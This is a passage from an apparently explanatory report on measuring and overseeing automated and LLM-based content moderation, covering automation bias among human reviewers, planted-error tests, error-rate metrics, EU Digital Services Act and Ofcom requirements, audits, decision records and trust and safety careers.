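Whether arguments are the better choice may depend on how often the AI is wrong. The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance, but if it is real, the arguments improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. With a system that is right 98% of the time, the single suggestion would then give higher overall accuracy but let more of the machine's errors through.

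The arguments didn't make people more cautious about removing posts either. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference could also be due to chance.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in extracts from community conversations. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 extracts. The labels chosen by a majority overlapped 40% with GPT-4's when people worked unaided, and 81–87% when other groups saw GPT-4's labels first, even if the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. The number of extracts labelled with one theme, about people basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from four to 19. People who saw suggestions felt more confident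 but didn't work faster.

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of company emissions. The researchers had inserted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. A model's misapplication of the exception for reclaimed slurs is much closer to the last kind of error.

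Participants also reported fewer errors if they had to type in the correct value. The extra work also discouraged them from "correcting" figures that were already right, so overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, although the researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half the participants.

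A model's explanation can make people trust the model more without helping them judge whether its predictions are right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations followed both right and wrong AI predictions more often, but their decisions were no more accurate.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. People who saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%, while those who saw only its answers scored 48.5% and the model alone scored 60%. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. Even so, people avoided fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

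Showing people evidence they can check themselves seems safer than showing them a model's explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers using passages retrieved from a document did about as well as those who had the full text, and worked faster. Those who got an LLM's explanation were also quick, but they trusted it too much. A moderation tool could show reviewers the relevant policy clause and the surrounding conversation instead of the model's argument for removal.

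### When people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the machine.

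If Meta is right that its language models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, asking those reviewers to check every decision could make the results worse. They would be more useful on the rules and languages where they still make fewer mistakes than the software. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before platforms made serious use of LLM moderators, so the pattern may not hold for newer systems.

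A machine can also help by pointing out what a person has overlooked. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether chatbot conversations were toxic. Participants always saw a verdict from one group of earlier annotators, and the correct answer was the majority view of all the annotators. With only that verdict, participants were right 49.8% of the time. Adding a model's direct prediction did not help (48.2%), but adding a list of cues that the verdict had missed raised accuracy to 60.9%, which is a large improvement but still a poor score on a yes-or-no question.

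Another option is to have software choose the cases and people decide them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated this approach on tweets. Fully automated moderation either removed a lot of harmless material or missed a lot of hate speech, but AI-guided human review could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets. Reviewing German tweets this way would take roughly 1,000 moderators, and Arabic tweets at least ten times as many.

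### What moderators told Bloomberg

In 2025, Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators, and all but one said their AI tools made the job harder (republished in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*). Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said her AI tool's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and added, "We don't even look at them."

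A moderator of TikTok videos from sub-Saharan Africa, whom Bloomberg called Kevin, said the automated tool failed up to 70% of the time. In one video, it picked out a car's fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour. He said that correcting the software took time away from more urgent problems. Michael Nkoko, who used to work for a Meta contractor, had to handle appeals against senseless removals while meeting the same daily quota.

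Reviewers who ignore every suggestion have escaped automation bias, but they also ignore the suggestions that are right.

Thirteen people can't represent a workforce of many thousands. Bloomberg doesn't explain how it chose them, and moderators with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Some also expected the software to replace them. The percentages are personal estimates and cover only the cases that reached a person. If the software handles the easy cases alone, its suggestions could be wrong on most of the cases Kadenova sees even if it is right on nearly all the others. TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage and that it set "firm quality benchmarks" for new tools.

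The interviews are more useful as a list of things to check. Kadenova's employer could have experts label a few hundred of the items she reviews, without showing them the tool's suggestions. If most of those suggestions were wrong, the company should fix the tool or switch it off before worrying about whether reviewers trust it enough.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

If a system is right in 98% of cases, a reviewer who approves every decision without reading the case will also be right 98% of the time. In 1,000 cases, that reviewer misses all 20 errors.

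A second reviewer reads every case and catches eight of the 20 errors, but also wrongly reverses 2% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 20. That leaves 32 mistakes and a score of 96.8%. This reviewer is more diligent but scores lower than the first, and has added more errors than they removed. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, catching 40% of the errors is worthwhile here only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than eight correct decisions, or about 0.8%.

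The same person would be far more useful on the 9,000 removals in the running example, because 10% of those are wrong. They would restore 360 of the 900 wrongly removed posts, but would also put 162 violating posts back online.

Demanding more disagreement from reviewers doesn't help, because they could comply by reversing decisions at random. Green notes that some official guidance nonetheless treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that people aren't really deciding.

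Agreement also makes the system look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when they scored its labels against those of people who had worked unaided, but 0.79 when they scored the same labels against those of people who had seen GPT-4's first. A team that judges an LLM moderator by how rarely reviewers change its decisions will overrate it in the same way.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

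A team can test whether reviewers catch machine errors by planting some in their ordinary queue. It takes cases with agreed answers and attaches a wrong machine verdict to each. A reviewer who catches 20 of 50 planted errors has a detection rate of 40%. Airport security uses a similar test, in which X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags.

With 50 planted errors, the 95% range around that 40% runs from about 26% to 54%. That range is narrow enough to show that the reviewer misses many errors, but too wide to rank them against a colleague who caught 25. The team also has to include cases with correct verdicts, since someone who reverses every decision would catch all 50 errors.

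Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. The AI was wrong on half of the illegal posts in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, and on four of the seven tables on which Beck and colleagues scored their participants. Reviewers who see one error in 50 cases may well do worse. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, one person has to review 5,000 cases to see 50 of them, which takes 50 hours. A team can get a result for a group of reviewers much sooner than for each individual.

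The best test cases are copies of mistakes the system really made, because reviewers soon learn to recognise artificial ones. The tests must also be kept separate from the live service, so that a reviewer who approves a planted error doesn't remove somebody's post. It seems fair to tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. If most reviewers miss the same kind of error, the problem is probably the tool, the rule or the quota.

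### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy, which Green considers promising, is to make reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Reviewers must then judge every case in full, which loses most of the time that a suggestion might have saved. That loss may be small, because in the main test by Schroeder and colleagues people took an average of 54 seconds per extract unaided and 66 to 91 seconds with suggestions, although some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions.

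Teams can run a version that takes less work by hiding the machine's decision from reviewers in a random tenth of cases. If reviewers uphold 98% of removals when they can see the decision but only 88% when they can't, the team knows that seeing it raises the rate by 10 percentage points.

Two reviewers who each catch 40% of errors will together catch 64% if their misses are unrelated. But if both see the same machine verdict, they will tend to miss the same errors, so the second review adds less. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, even the majority view of five people moved sharply towards GPT-4's. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the machine's verdict nor the first reviewer's. This at least doubles the cost of review, so it makes most sense for account bans and reports to the police.

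Reviewers also need enough time. Giving them a minute per post instead of 36 seconds would cut each reviewer's output from 100 posts an hour to 60, so the same queue would need two-thirds more staff. But more time doesn't guarantee better checking. Beck and colleagues' participants spent the same average time, 55 seconds, on the tables they got right as on those they got wrong.

Finally, reviewers need the power to reverse a decision, and reversing it should take no more effort than approving it. Some government agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this requirement. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that it would lead reviewers to report fewer errors. A team could instead ask for a short reason for every decision, whether the reviewer approves or reverses it. If each reason took ten seconds,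 the 9,000 daily removals in the running example would require 25 more hours of work a day.

### When only the hardest cases are left

Green, citing research that goes back to 1983, notes that automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder and erode people's skills. Moderators who see only disputed slurs may lose their sense of how people ordinarily use the words, and new recruits have no easy cases to learn from. The company may not notice the lack of skill until a bug forces it to switch off a rule and send thousands of ordinary posts back to moderators.

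Green's evidence for this comes from other kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly moderators lose their skills. A team could measure this by having reviewers judge a new set of reference cases without AI help every few months and comparing the results over time.

Rotating reviewers through ordinary cases should help preserve those skills. A reviewer who spent a tenth of an eight-hour shift on posts with no machine verdict would judge about 80 of them a day. If the team drew those posts at random, it could also use the labels to estimate the system's error rates.

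Rotation also gives people a break from the worst material, which they may otherwise see more of as automation expands. TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer videos under its policy on shocking and graphic content as software took over more of this work. That is good for the workforce as a whole, but it doesn't show how much graphic material each remaining moderator saw.

Suppose 100 reviewers handle 10,000 cases a day, of which 1,000 are graphic, so each person sees ten graphic cases. Software then starts handling 600 of the graphic cases and 8,000 of the others. Reviewers as a group now see 60% fewer graphic cases. But only 1,400 cases are left, and if the company keeps just 14 reviewers, each will see about 29 graphic cases a day. A company should track exposure per person and limit it, which means employing more reviewers than the size of the queue alone would require.

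Kevin told Bloomberg that he and his colleagues were suffering from "real depression" and that he planned to leave.

Software can make some of the material easier to look at. According to The Star, researchers say that showing upsetting images in black and white benefits moderators' mental health. *HateBuffer* (2025) does something similar with text by altering hate speech before moderators read it. Both methods could hide a detail that matters, such as blood in a photograph or the exact word in an insult, so reviewers need a way to see the original. A team can use planted errors to check whether reviewers miss more with the altered version, but it should choose the mildest cases that can test this, because each graphic test case adds to the upsetting material reviewers have to see.

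## Legal duties and outside auditors

A company that plants errors in its reviewers' queues can keep the results private, but EU and UK law limits that discretion. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services to publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation, and the largest ones to pay for outside audits. In the UK, Ofcom's codes of practice describe what a service should do.

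### What the Digital Services Act requires

The duties depend on the type and size of the service. These are the main ones for automated moderation in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022):

| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish a yearly moderation report, with the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | Online intermediaries, except small firms |
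| 17 | Give users reasons for a restriction and disclose any automation | Hosting services of any size |
| 20(6) | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and never leave them solely to software | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Very large platforms and search engines |
| 42 | Report every six months | Very large platforms and search engines |
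| 42(2) | Break down accuracy by official EU language | Very large platforms |

Small firms have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Very large services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission has designated 28 of them, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox joined the list in August 2026 and have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

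Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools, but the Act doesn't define an error. Companies must also describe the tools' purposes and any safeguards.

The breakdown by language is potentially the most useful part of these reports, but it covers only the EU's 24 official languages. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic, Turkish or Russian, and a platform could moderate posts in those languages badly without the breakdown showing it.

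Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users whether software helped detect their post, as well as whether it helped decide what to do about it. If software found a post and a person removed it, the platform should tell the user that software found it.

Article 20(6) is harder to interpret. It rules out sending an appeal through the same software and returning the result with nobody involved, but it doesn't specify how long a person must spend on the case or what they must look at. A reviewer who approves the software's answer in five seconds has taken part in the decision but done very little for the user.

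### What TikTok's error rate means

In its 2026 report, TikTok said that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review and that it later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

The meaning of this figure depends on how TikTok confirmed the decisions. If experts rechecked a random sample, it is an estimate of precision. If TikTok counted every removal as accurate unless a user appealed successfully, the figure could leave out most of the mistakes. In the running example, 900 of the 9,000 removals are wrong and users successfully appeal 180 of those, so the first method would give about 90% and the second 98%.

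| What counts as the error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals as a share of removals | 900 / 9,000 | 10% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 180 / 9,000 | 2% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 180 / 585 | 31% |
| Missed violations as a share of violations | 1,900 / 10,000 | 19% |
| Both kinds of mistake as a share of all posts | 2,800 / 1,000,000 | 0.28% |

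A company could put any of these in a report and call it an error rate.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) identified this problem before the first reports came out. They pointed out that literal accuracy is a poor measure when violations are rare, and that the law left open which posts a company should test and whose answers count as correct. They concluded that, without further specification, the law allowed deficient reporting.

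Even TikTok's own figures are hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, and its error rate appears to have tripled since then, from 0.8% to 2.4%. But the newer report includes comments for the first time, and the number of removals rose from about 27.8 million to 112 million. Suppose, for simplicity, that both accuracy figures cover all removals and that the extra 84 million were all comments. If TikTok was still 99.2% accurate on everything else, an error rate of about 2.9% on comments would explain the whole change.

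Comparing TikTok with Meta is harder still, because Meta's precision figure for Facebook is a global estimate from labelled samples, while TikTok's error rate covers automated decisions in the EU. The platforms also have different rules and mixes of content. Meta's latest figure, 91%, implies an error rate of 9%, nearly four times TikTok's, but Facebook might still be the more accurate of the two if TikTok's figure depends on appeals.

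The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates to make the reports easier to compare. The largest platforms had to file their first reports in the new format by the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026). The templates help researchers find the same field in every report, but they can't ensure that two companies' labellers would label the same post the same way.

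The data also has quality problems. In December 2026, the European Commission brought platforms and national regulators together to discuss them, along with inconsistencies in how companies apply the reporting rules, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Snap, which owns Snapchat, had already replaced its report for late 2025 with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), about a month after the original. It kept the original available, which lets readers see what changed.

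A fair comparison would need one group of experts to label a random sample of removals from each platform under that platform's own rules. It would still not measure the violations that each platform missed.

Most of the other numbers in these reports are counts, which can't show mistakes. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that no metric can show how good a system's decisions are until people have evaluated them. For example, TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. Without an estimate of how many AI videos TikTok missed, the total could mean that it labelled nearly all of them or only a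 small share.

### What the auditors check

The yearly audit is supposed to test claims like these. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. The term comes from accounting and means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The audit must also cover the whole period, so a company can't pass by having good controls only on the day the auditor visits. Audits may still miss short failures. An auditor who examined records from 25 random days in a year would have only about a one in five chance of including any day of a three-day bug.

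The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is simply positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so.

The reports on different companies have a similar structure. Google's (2025) published audit of its app store, which covers June 2024 to May 2025, begins with management's own verdict on each provision of the law, followed by the accountants' report. X (2025) also published a management statement and an appendix on the auditor's tests, including their timing and results. A trust and safety team should read an appendix like that before the conclusions, because a positive opinion on automated moderation means little if the auditor looked at only a few posts.

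The 2026 audits began appearing late in the year, and some were still missing on 1 December. One of the clearest disputes concerns Pornhub. Scott and Jahangir report that the company again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and put adult users' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

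FTI could see from Pornhub's own documents that the company had decided against age checks, but an auditor assessing automated moderation needs evidence about individual decisions. Suppose the platform in the running example reports an error rate of 2%, based on its 180 successful appeals. The auditor could confirm that figure by counting the reversals in the appeal log and dividing by 9,000. However, if experts labelled 100 random removals, they would find about ten mistakes. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding that many would be less than one in 10,000.

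For Article 20(6), the auditor could draw 60 complaint decisions at random and check each for evidence that a person took part. If software alone had decided 5% of complaints, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such case. To find out whether the reviewers used any judgement, the auditor would also need to know how long they spent on each complaint and how often they caught planted errors.

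Gjorgjiev (2026), writing for the accounting firm KPMG, found that 79% of opinions in the second round of audits were positive, but 19 platforms still received a negative opinion overall. Auditors judge each obligation separately, and failing one is enough for a negative overall opinion. Neither number is a good measure of moderation, because an opinion on a platform's advertising archive counts as much as one on its error rates.

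### Who pays the auditors

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so a firm that criticises a client may lose the work. For example, FTI was harsher on X than other auditors were on their clients, including on obligations the Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X responded by hiring another firm, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations.

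Under the Act, an auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Pornhub's two bad ratings show that a paid auditor can be critical. But none of these rules stops a company from replacing a critical auditor after one year.

One solution would be for the Commission to choose the auditors. It already charges very large services an annual fee for supervising them, so it could collect the cost of audits in the same way.

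Google's reply to its auditors cites the detailed audit rules that the Commission issued in October 2023. These rules create a common framework, but auditors still choose many of their own tests and samples. When one firm is harsher than another, it is hard to tell whether its client is worse or its tests are stricter. Having two firms audit the same service for a year would help to show which. KPMG (2026) found no published audit for Temu or the pornography site XNXX as of December 2025.

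Zornetta (2026) calls the audits one of the Act's most significant innovations because outsiders previously had no way to verify what platforms disclosed, and critics had long dismissed transparency reports as public relations. Researchers can check some disclosures without an auditor. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compares Instagram's various legal disclosures and treats contradictions as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. This method can expose careless reporting, but it can't detect a mistake that a company repeats in every document.

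The Commission can also investigate a platform without waiting for an auditor to find a problem, and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. It is also evaluating the Act as a whole, including how platforms handle complaints, and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

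### What Ofcom asks for

Ofcom's codes describe steps that services can take to meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. A service may take other steps if it can show that they meet the same duties.

The codes that took effect in March 2025 recommend that large services, and smaller ones with several serious risks, set targets for the speed and accuracy of their moderation and measure their performance. The codes don't set a minimum accuracy. For technology that matches uploads against known child abuse images, they recommend that people review an appropriate proportion of the matches. A service can therefore remove most matches automatically, but people should check enough of them to notice a faulty database.

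On 16 November 2026, the government laid more demanding measures before Parliament, in the form of changes to four codes and a new code on proactive technology (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). They cover the detection of previously unknown child abuse images and recommend that services ban users who share such material. They are expected to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Combining detection with bans makes false positives more serious, because someone could lose their account as well as a photograph if a detector makes a mistake.

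In June 2026, Ofcom also recommended that some services write a crisis protocol and monitor for signs that a crisis is beginning. The recommendation covers large services with at least a medium risk of certain harms and high-risk services of any size. After a crisis, these services should record an analysis of what happened, according to Mondaq's *Services Caught By The OSA Need A Crisis Response Protocol, Says Ofcom* (2026). That analysis would be a good place to document emergency threshold changes like the ones Meta made for Israel and Gaza in 2023.

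Two other proposals are still at the consultation stage. Ofcom wants the largest services, including Facebook, TikTok and Reddit, to search their own appeals data for signs that they treat political viewpoints inconsistently. This is worth doing, but the data could easily mislead them if one camp appeals more often than another. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 450 posts from each of two political camps. If 20% of the wronged users in one camp appeal, and 10% in the other, the platform will reverse 90 removals for one side and 45 for the other, even though it treated both equally. Reviewing a random sample of removals from each camp would avoid this problem.

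The other proposal, from Ofcom (2026), would require services to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a report. Ofcom is taking comments until 20 January 2027. A service with a long queue could meet the deadline by removing everything people report, so it should measure wrongful removals as well as response times.

### The Oversight Board as an outside check

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which is neither a regulator nor an auditor. The board chooses individual cases, and Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on the posts involved but can reject its wider recommendations. These rulings can expose faults that a metric would miss, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because the board picks cases that raise difficult questions.

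In July 2024, the board ruled on AI-made or AI-altered nude images of two public figures. Meta had removed the one resembling an American woman, but it removed the one resembling an Indian woman only after the board took up the case. Meta said it had relied on media reports when it added the American image to its matching database, and that there were no such reports about the Indian one. Victims who aren't famous almost never get press coverage, so this approach would have failed most of the people who needed it. An audit that checked only whether the database matched images correctly could have missed this problem.

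In its 2024 paper on automation, the Oversight Board argued that companies shouldn't evaluate models only on English tests, or on combined tests in which English dominates. It wanted them to keep testing how systems perform for the users most at risk, to consult human rights experts early in design, and to give outside researchers access to data. It also said companies should tell users whether a person or a machine took down their post, as EU law already required.

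The board's leaders returned to these themes in March 2026, when Meta announced its plans for more advanced AI. Aswad and colleagues asked for audits, published test results, independent oversight, more data gathering, and evidence of how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also worried that language models would decide what people may say without human rights at the centre of those decisions.

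Meta could meet the request for results from conflict zones by publishing precision for each region, with sample sizes, so the board could see whether it fell during a war. Auditing whether a model is aligned with human rights is much harder, because experts would first have to agree on what that means for particular posts. Meta has promised to share "both successes and challenges" as its AI enforcement expands and to seek the board's feedback, but it hasn't agreed to let the board test the models.

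### Records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

An auditor, regulator or dispute body can check a decision only if the company has kept the evidence. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe judged platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases but could not judge most disputes on their merits because content was missing.

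To make a decision traceable, a team needs records that answer these questions:

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| What did the user post? | The content and any context that the system or reviewer saw, as they were at the time |
| Which rule applied? | The versions of the policy and the policy prompt |
| What did the software do? | Each component's output, the model version, the threshold and any database match |
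| What did people do? | Each reviewer's role, time spent, decision and reasons, and whether they saw the machine's verdict first |
| What did the user learn? | The notice, any complaint and the reply |
| Who changed the system? | Each change, its date, the reason and the person who approved it |
| How did the company calculate its error rate? | The sampling method, the posts sampled, the original labels and the final answers |

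The company should store an LLM's answer when the model gives it, because rerunning the model may give a different answer and the supplier may withdraw the model.

Teams also need records of posts left up so that they can investigate missed violations. Keeping full records of all 991,000 of these posts each day would be expensive and would store a lot of personal data. A team could keep full records only for posts that users reported and a random 1% of the rest (about 9,900 a day), and keep just the scores and version numbers for the others. It should set a date for deleting these records that allows enough time for complaints and the next audit. Teams need separate legal advice on illegal images, because keeping a copy as evidence may be a crime.

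A team can test its records before an auditor does. It could pick 60 old decisions at random and ask a colleague who was not involved in making them to review the files. If the colleague can explain all 60, the share of decisions with inadequate records is probably below 5%.

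## The skills the work needs and where the team sits in a company

Someone who reviews 60 old decisions to test a company's records has to understand the rules, read the languages involved and interpret the models' outputs. Few people can do all of that alone, and even a team with all these skills will achieve little unless somebody acts on its findings. Whether anyone does depends largely on who manages the team and what it has the power to switch off.

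### What the tasks require

| Task | Main skills | A likely mistake without them |
|---|---|---|
| Build a reference set | Policy interpretation, language and cultural knowledge | Labelling a reclaimed slur as an attack |
| Estimate error rates | Sampling and statistics | Treating the overturn rate as the error rate |
| Draw a sample from the logs | Querying data | Leaving out part of the removals |
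| Change an LLM moderator's rule | Writing and testing policy prompts | Fixing one kind of post and breaking another |
| Find the cause of a failure | Incident analysis | Rewriting a rule when the fault is in the code |
| Get the fault fixed | Explaining findings to engineers and executives | Writing an accurate report that nobody acts on |

Querying data usually means writing SQL, a language for retrieving records from a database. Mistakes in a query can be hard to spot. For example, an analyst who wants March's removals but selects posts by upload date will miss any older posts that a new model removed that month.

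Most real problems need several of these skills at once. Suppose precision falls from 90% in one quarter to 87% in the next, based on 400 removals each time. Someone who knows statistics would point out that the fall could be due to chance. A policy specialist might remember that the rule changed halfway through the second quarter. A Tamil speaker might notice that most of the new mistakes involve one Tamil phrase, which would point to a real fault regardless of the overall figures. An employer could use a problem like this in job interviews.

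### What employers ask for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its trust and safety team Safeguards. In its job advert *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards*, the company looks for at least four years' experience in machine learning, proficiency in Python, SQL and large language models, and an ability to explain technical ideas to non-technical colleagues. The engineer would build models that detect harmful behaviour, improve automated enforcement and analyse user reports of inappropriate accounts. The salary is $315,000 to $425,000.

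The skills listed in the advert cover querying data, explaining findings and some of the incident analysis. The advert doesn't mention sampling, foreign languages or experience of applying a content policy. This is an engineering job, so Anthropic may well hire other people for those skills. But an engineer with only the listed skills could build a detector and still need someone else to judge whether its decisions were right.

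TSPA's list of typical roles divides the same skills between departments. None of the roles is specifically for writing or testing policy prompts, though TSPA warns that the list is incomplete. That work could reasonably go to policy staff, since they write the rules.

Alice Hunsberger is the head of trust and safety at Musubi, a company that builds moderation technology. In All Tech Is Human's *Alice Hunsberger profile interview*, she lists careful prompt writing among her daily tasks and describes herself as a translator between trust and safety teams and the people who design the technology.

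Before platforms used LLMs to moderate content, employers put a lot of weight on temperament. Toby Shulruff gathered more than 100 job postings in 2021 and 2022 for a research project, *Trust & Safety*, and found that platforms wanted people with "passion" but also "tact" and a "calm demeanor". Those qualities still matter when someone has to tell an engineering team that its new model is wrongly removing posts.

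### The gap between subject knowledge and technical skill

Trust and safety analysts usually specialise in a kind of harm rather than in software. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five six-hour workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism. It concludes that there is a significant barrier between what analysts know and the technical expertise needed to write prompts, fine-tune models and design AI agents.

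The researchers didn't measure this gap. They chose participants for their knowledge of a field rather than of AI, although many had extensive experience with generative AI. The conclusion comes from the researchers' discussion of how AI could speed up investigations, not from the workshop findings. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which hosted the workshops. The last workshop was in January 2025.

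The gap is plausible, but it is probably much narrower for prompts than for the other tasks. Someone who has spent years writing instructions for human reviewers already knows much of what a policy prompt requires. When Dave Willner got GPT-4's decisions to match his own, he brought the policy knowledge and a couple of engineers helped him. An analyst could learn enough about sampling in a few weeks to test a prompt. Fine-tuning a model is much closer to the job Anthropic advertises, which calls for four years of experience.

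LLMs can also write SQL, so analysts no longer need to be fluent in it. They still need to know enough to notice when a query selects posts by the wrong date.

Kelley and colleagues recommend keeping strong policy and subject experts in the company to review experiments with generative AI. They also suggest that companies share golden datasets and prompt designs that work well. Sharing would help smaller teams most, but a prompt that works under one platform's hate speech rules would need retesting under another's.

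### Who can move from front-line review

Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety professionals between June 2023 and July 2024 for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Most were or had been managers or directors. Thirteen had worked as content moderators and seven in customer support.

Reviewers can therefore rise to senior jobs, but these figures don't show how many do, because the researchers mainly interviewed people who had already risen. If a company with 1,000 reviewers gave 14 of its 50 oversight jobs to former reviewers, it would match the study's proportion of about 28%, but only 1.4% of the reviewers would have moved. Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees also had at least ten years' experience, so they started their careers when the industry was much younger.

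A computing degree doesn't seem to have been essential. Of the 27 people who mentioned what they had studied, five named computer science, eight political science, and six social work or psychology. But most of them entered the field before LLM moderators existed, and employers may now be less flexible.

Reviewers who already train colleagues, decide appeals or label reference sets probably have the best chance of moving into audit work. They are used to explaining why a decision is right, and would mainly have to learn sampling and how to query data. A reviewer who has spent three years on a single queue of spam reports would have much more to learn.

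Geography is another obstacle. According to Tech Policy Press' *Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, most full-time trust and safety staff work in places such as North America and Europe, while a disproportionate share of moderators and data labellers work in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, India and the Philippines. One interviewee, whom Shulruff and Menking call Seema, said that few senior leaders worked in India or elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. Even staff there who worked late could reach colleagues in the United States for only three or four hours a day. She thought they had to work almost twice as hard for the same opportunities.

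A company that needs someone to check its moderation in Swahili may already be paying for that person's time through a contractor in Nairobi. Unless it hires from its contractors, it will probably look for the same skills elsewhere and pay more for them.

### How newcomers would learn the job

Hunsberger began as a front-line moderator at the dating site OkCupid and later became a vice-president at Grindr. She told All Tech Is Human that her exact path probably won't exist any more, and that entry-level jobs have become more siloed. PwC forecasts that front-line moderation volume will level off and eventually decline. As software handles the easy cases, experienced reviewers may lose skills that newcomers may never get the chance to learn.

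Teams could train newcomers on the labelling they already need for measurement. For example, a trainee could label the same 400 removals as the experts without seeing their answers, then discuss every disagreement with one of them. The labelling would take about four hours at 100 posts an hour, and the discussion would take longer. Only the experts' labels would be used in the estimate, so the trainee's mistakes wouldn't affect it.

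Appeals would be even better to practice on, since 31% of the appealed removals in the running example were wrong. A random sample of posts left up would teach very little, because only about two in 1,000 break a rule.

It is difficult to get companies to pay for training. A new front-line reviewer gets through a queue from the first month, whereas a trainee who labels posts that experts have also labelled produces nothing the company strictly needs. Companies will be tempted to hire experienced people from rivals instead, which works only while some rivals still train people.

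### Responsibility with limited autonomy

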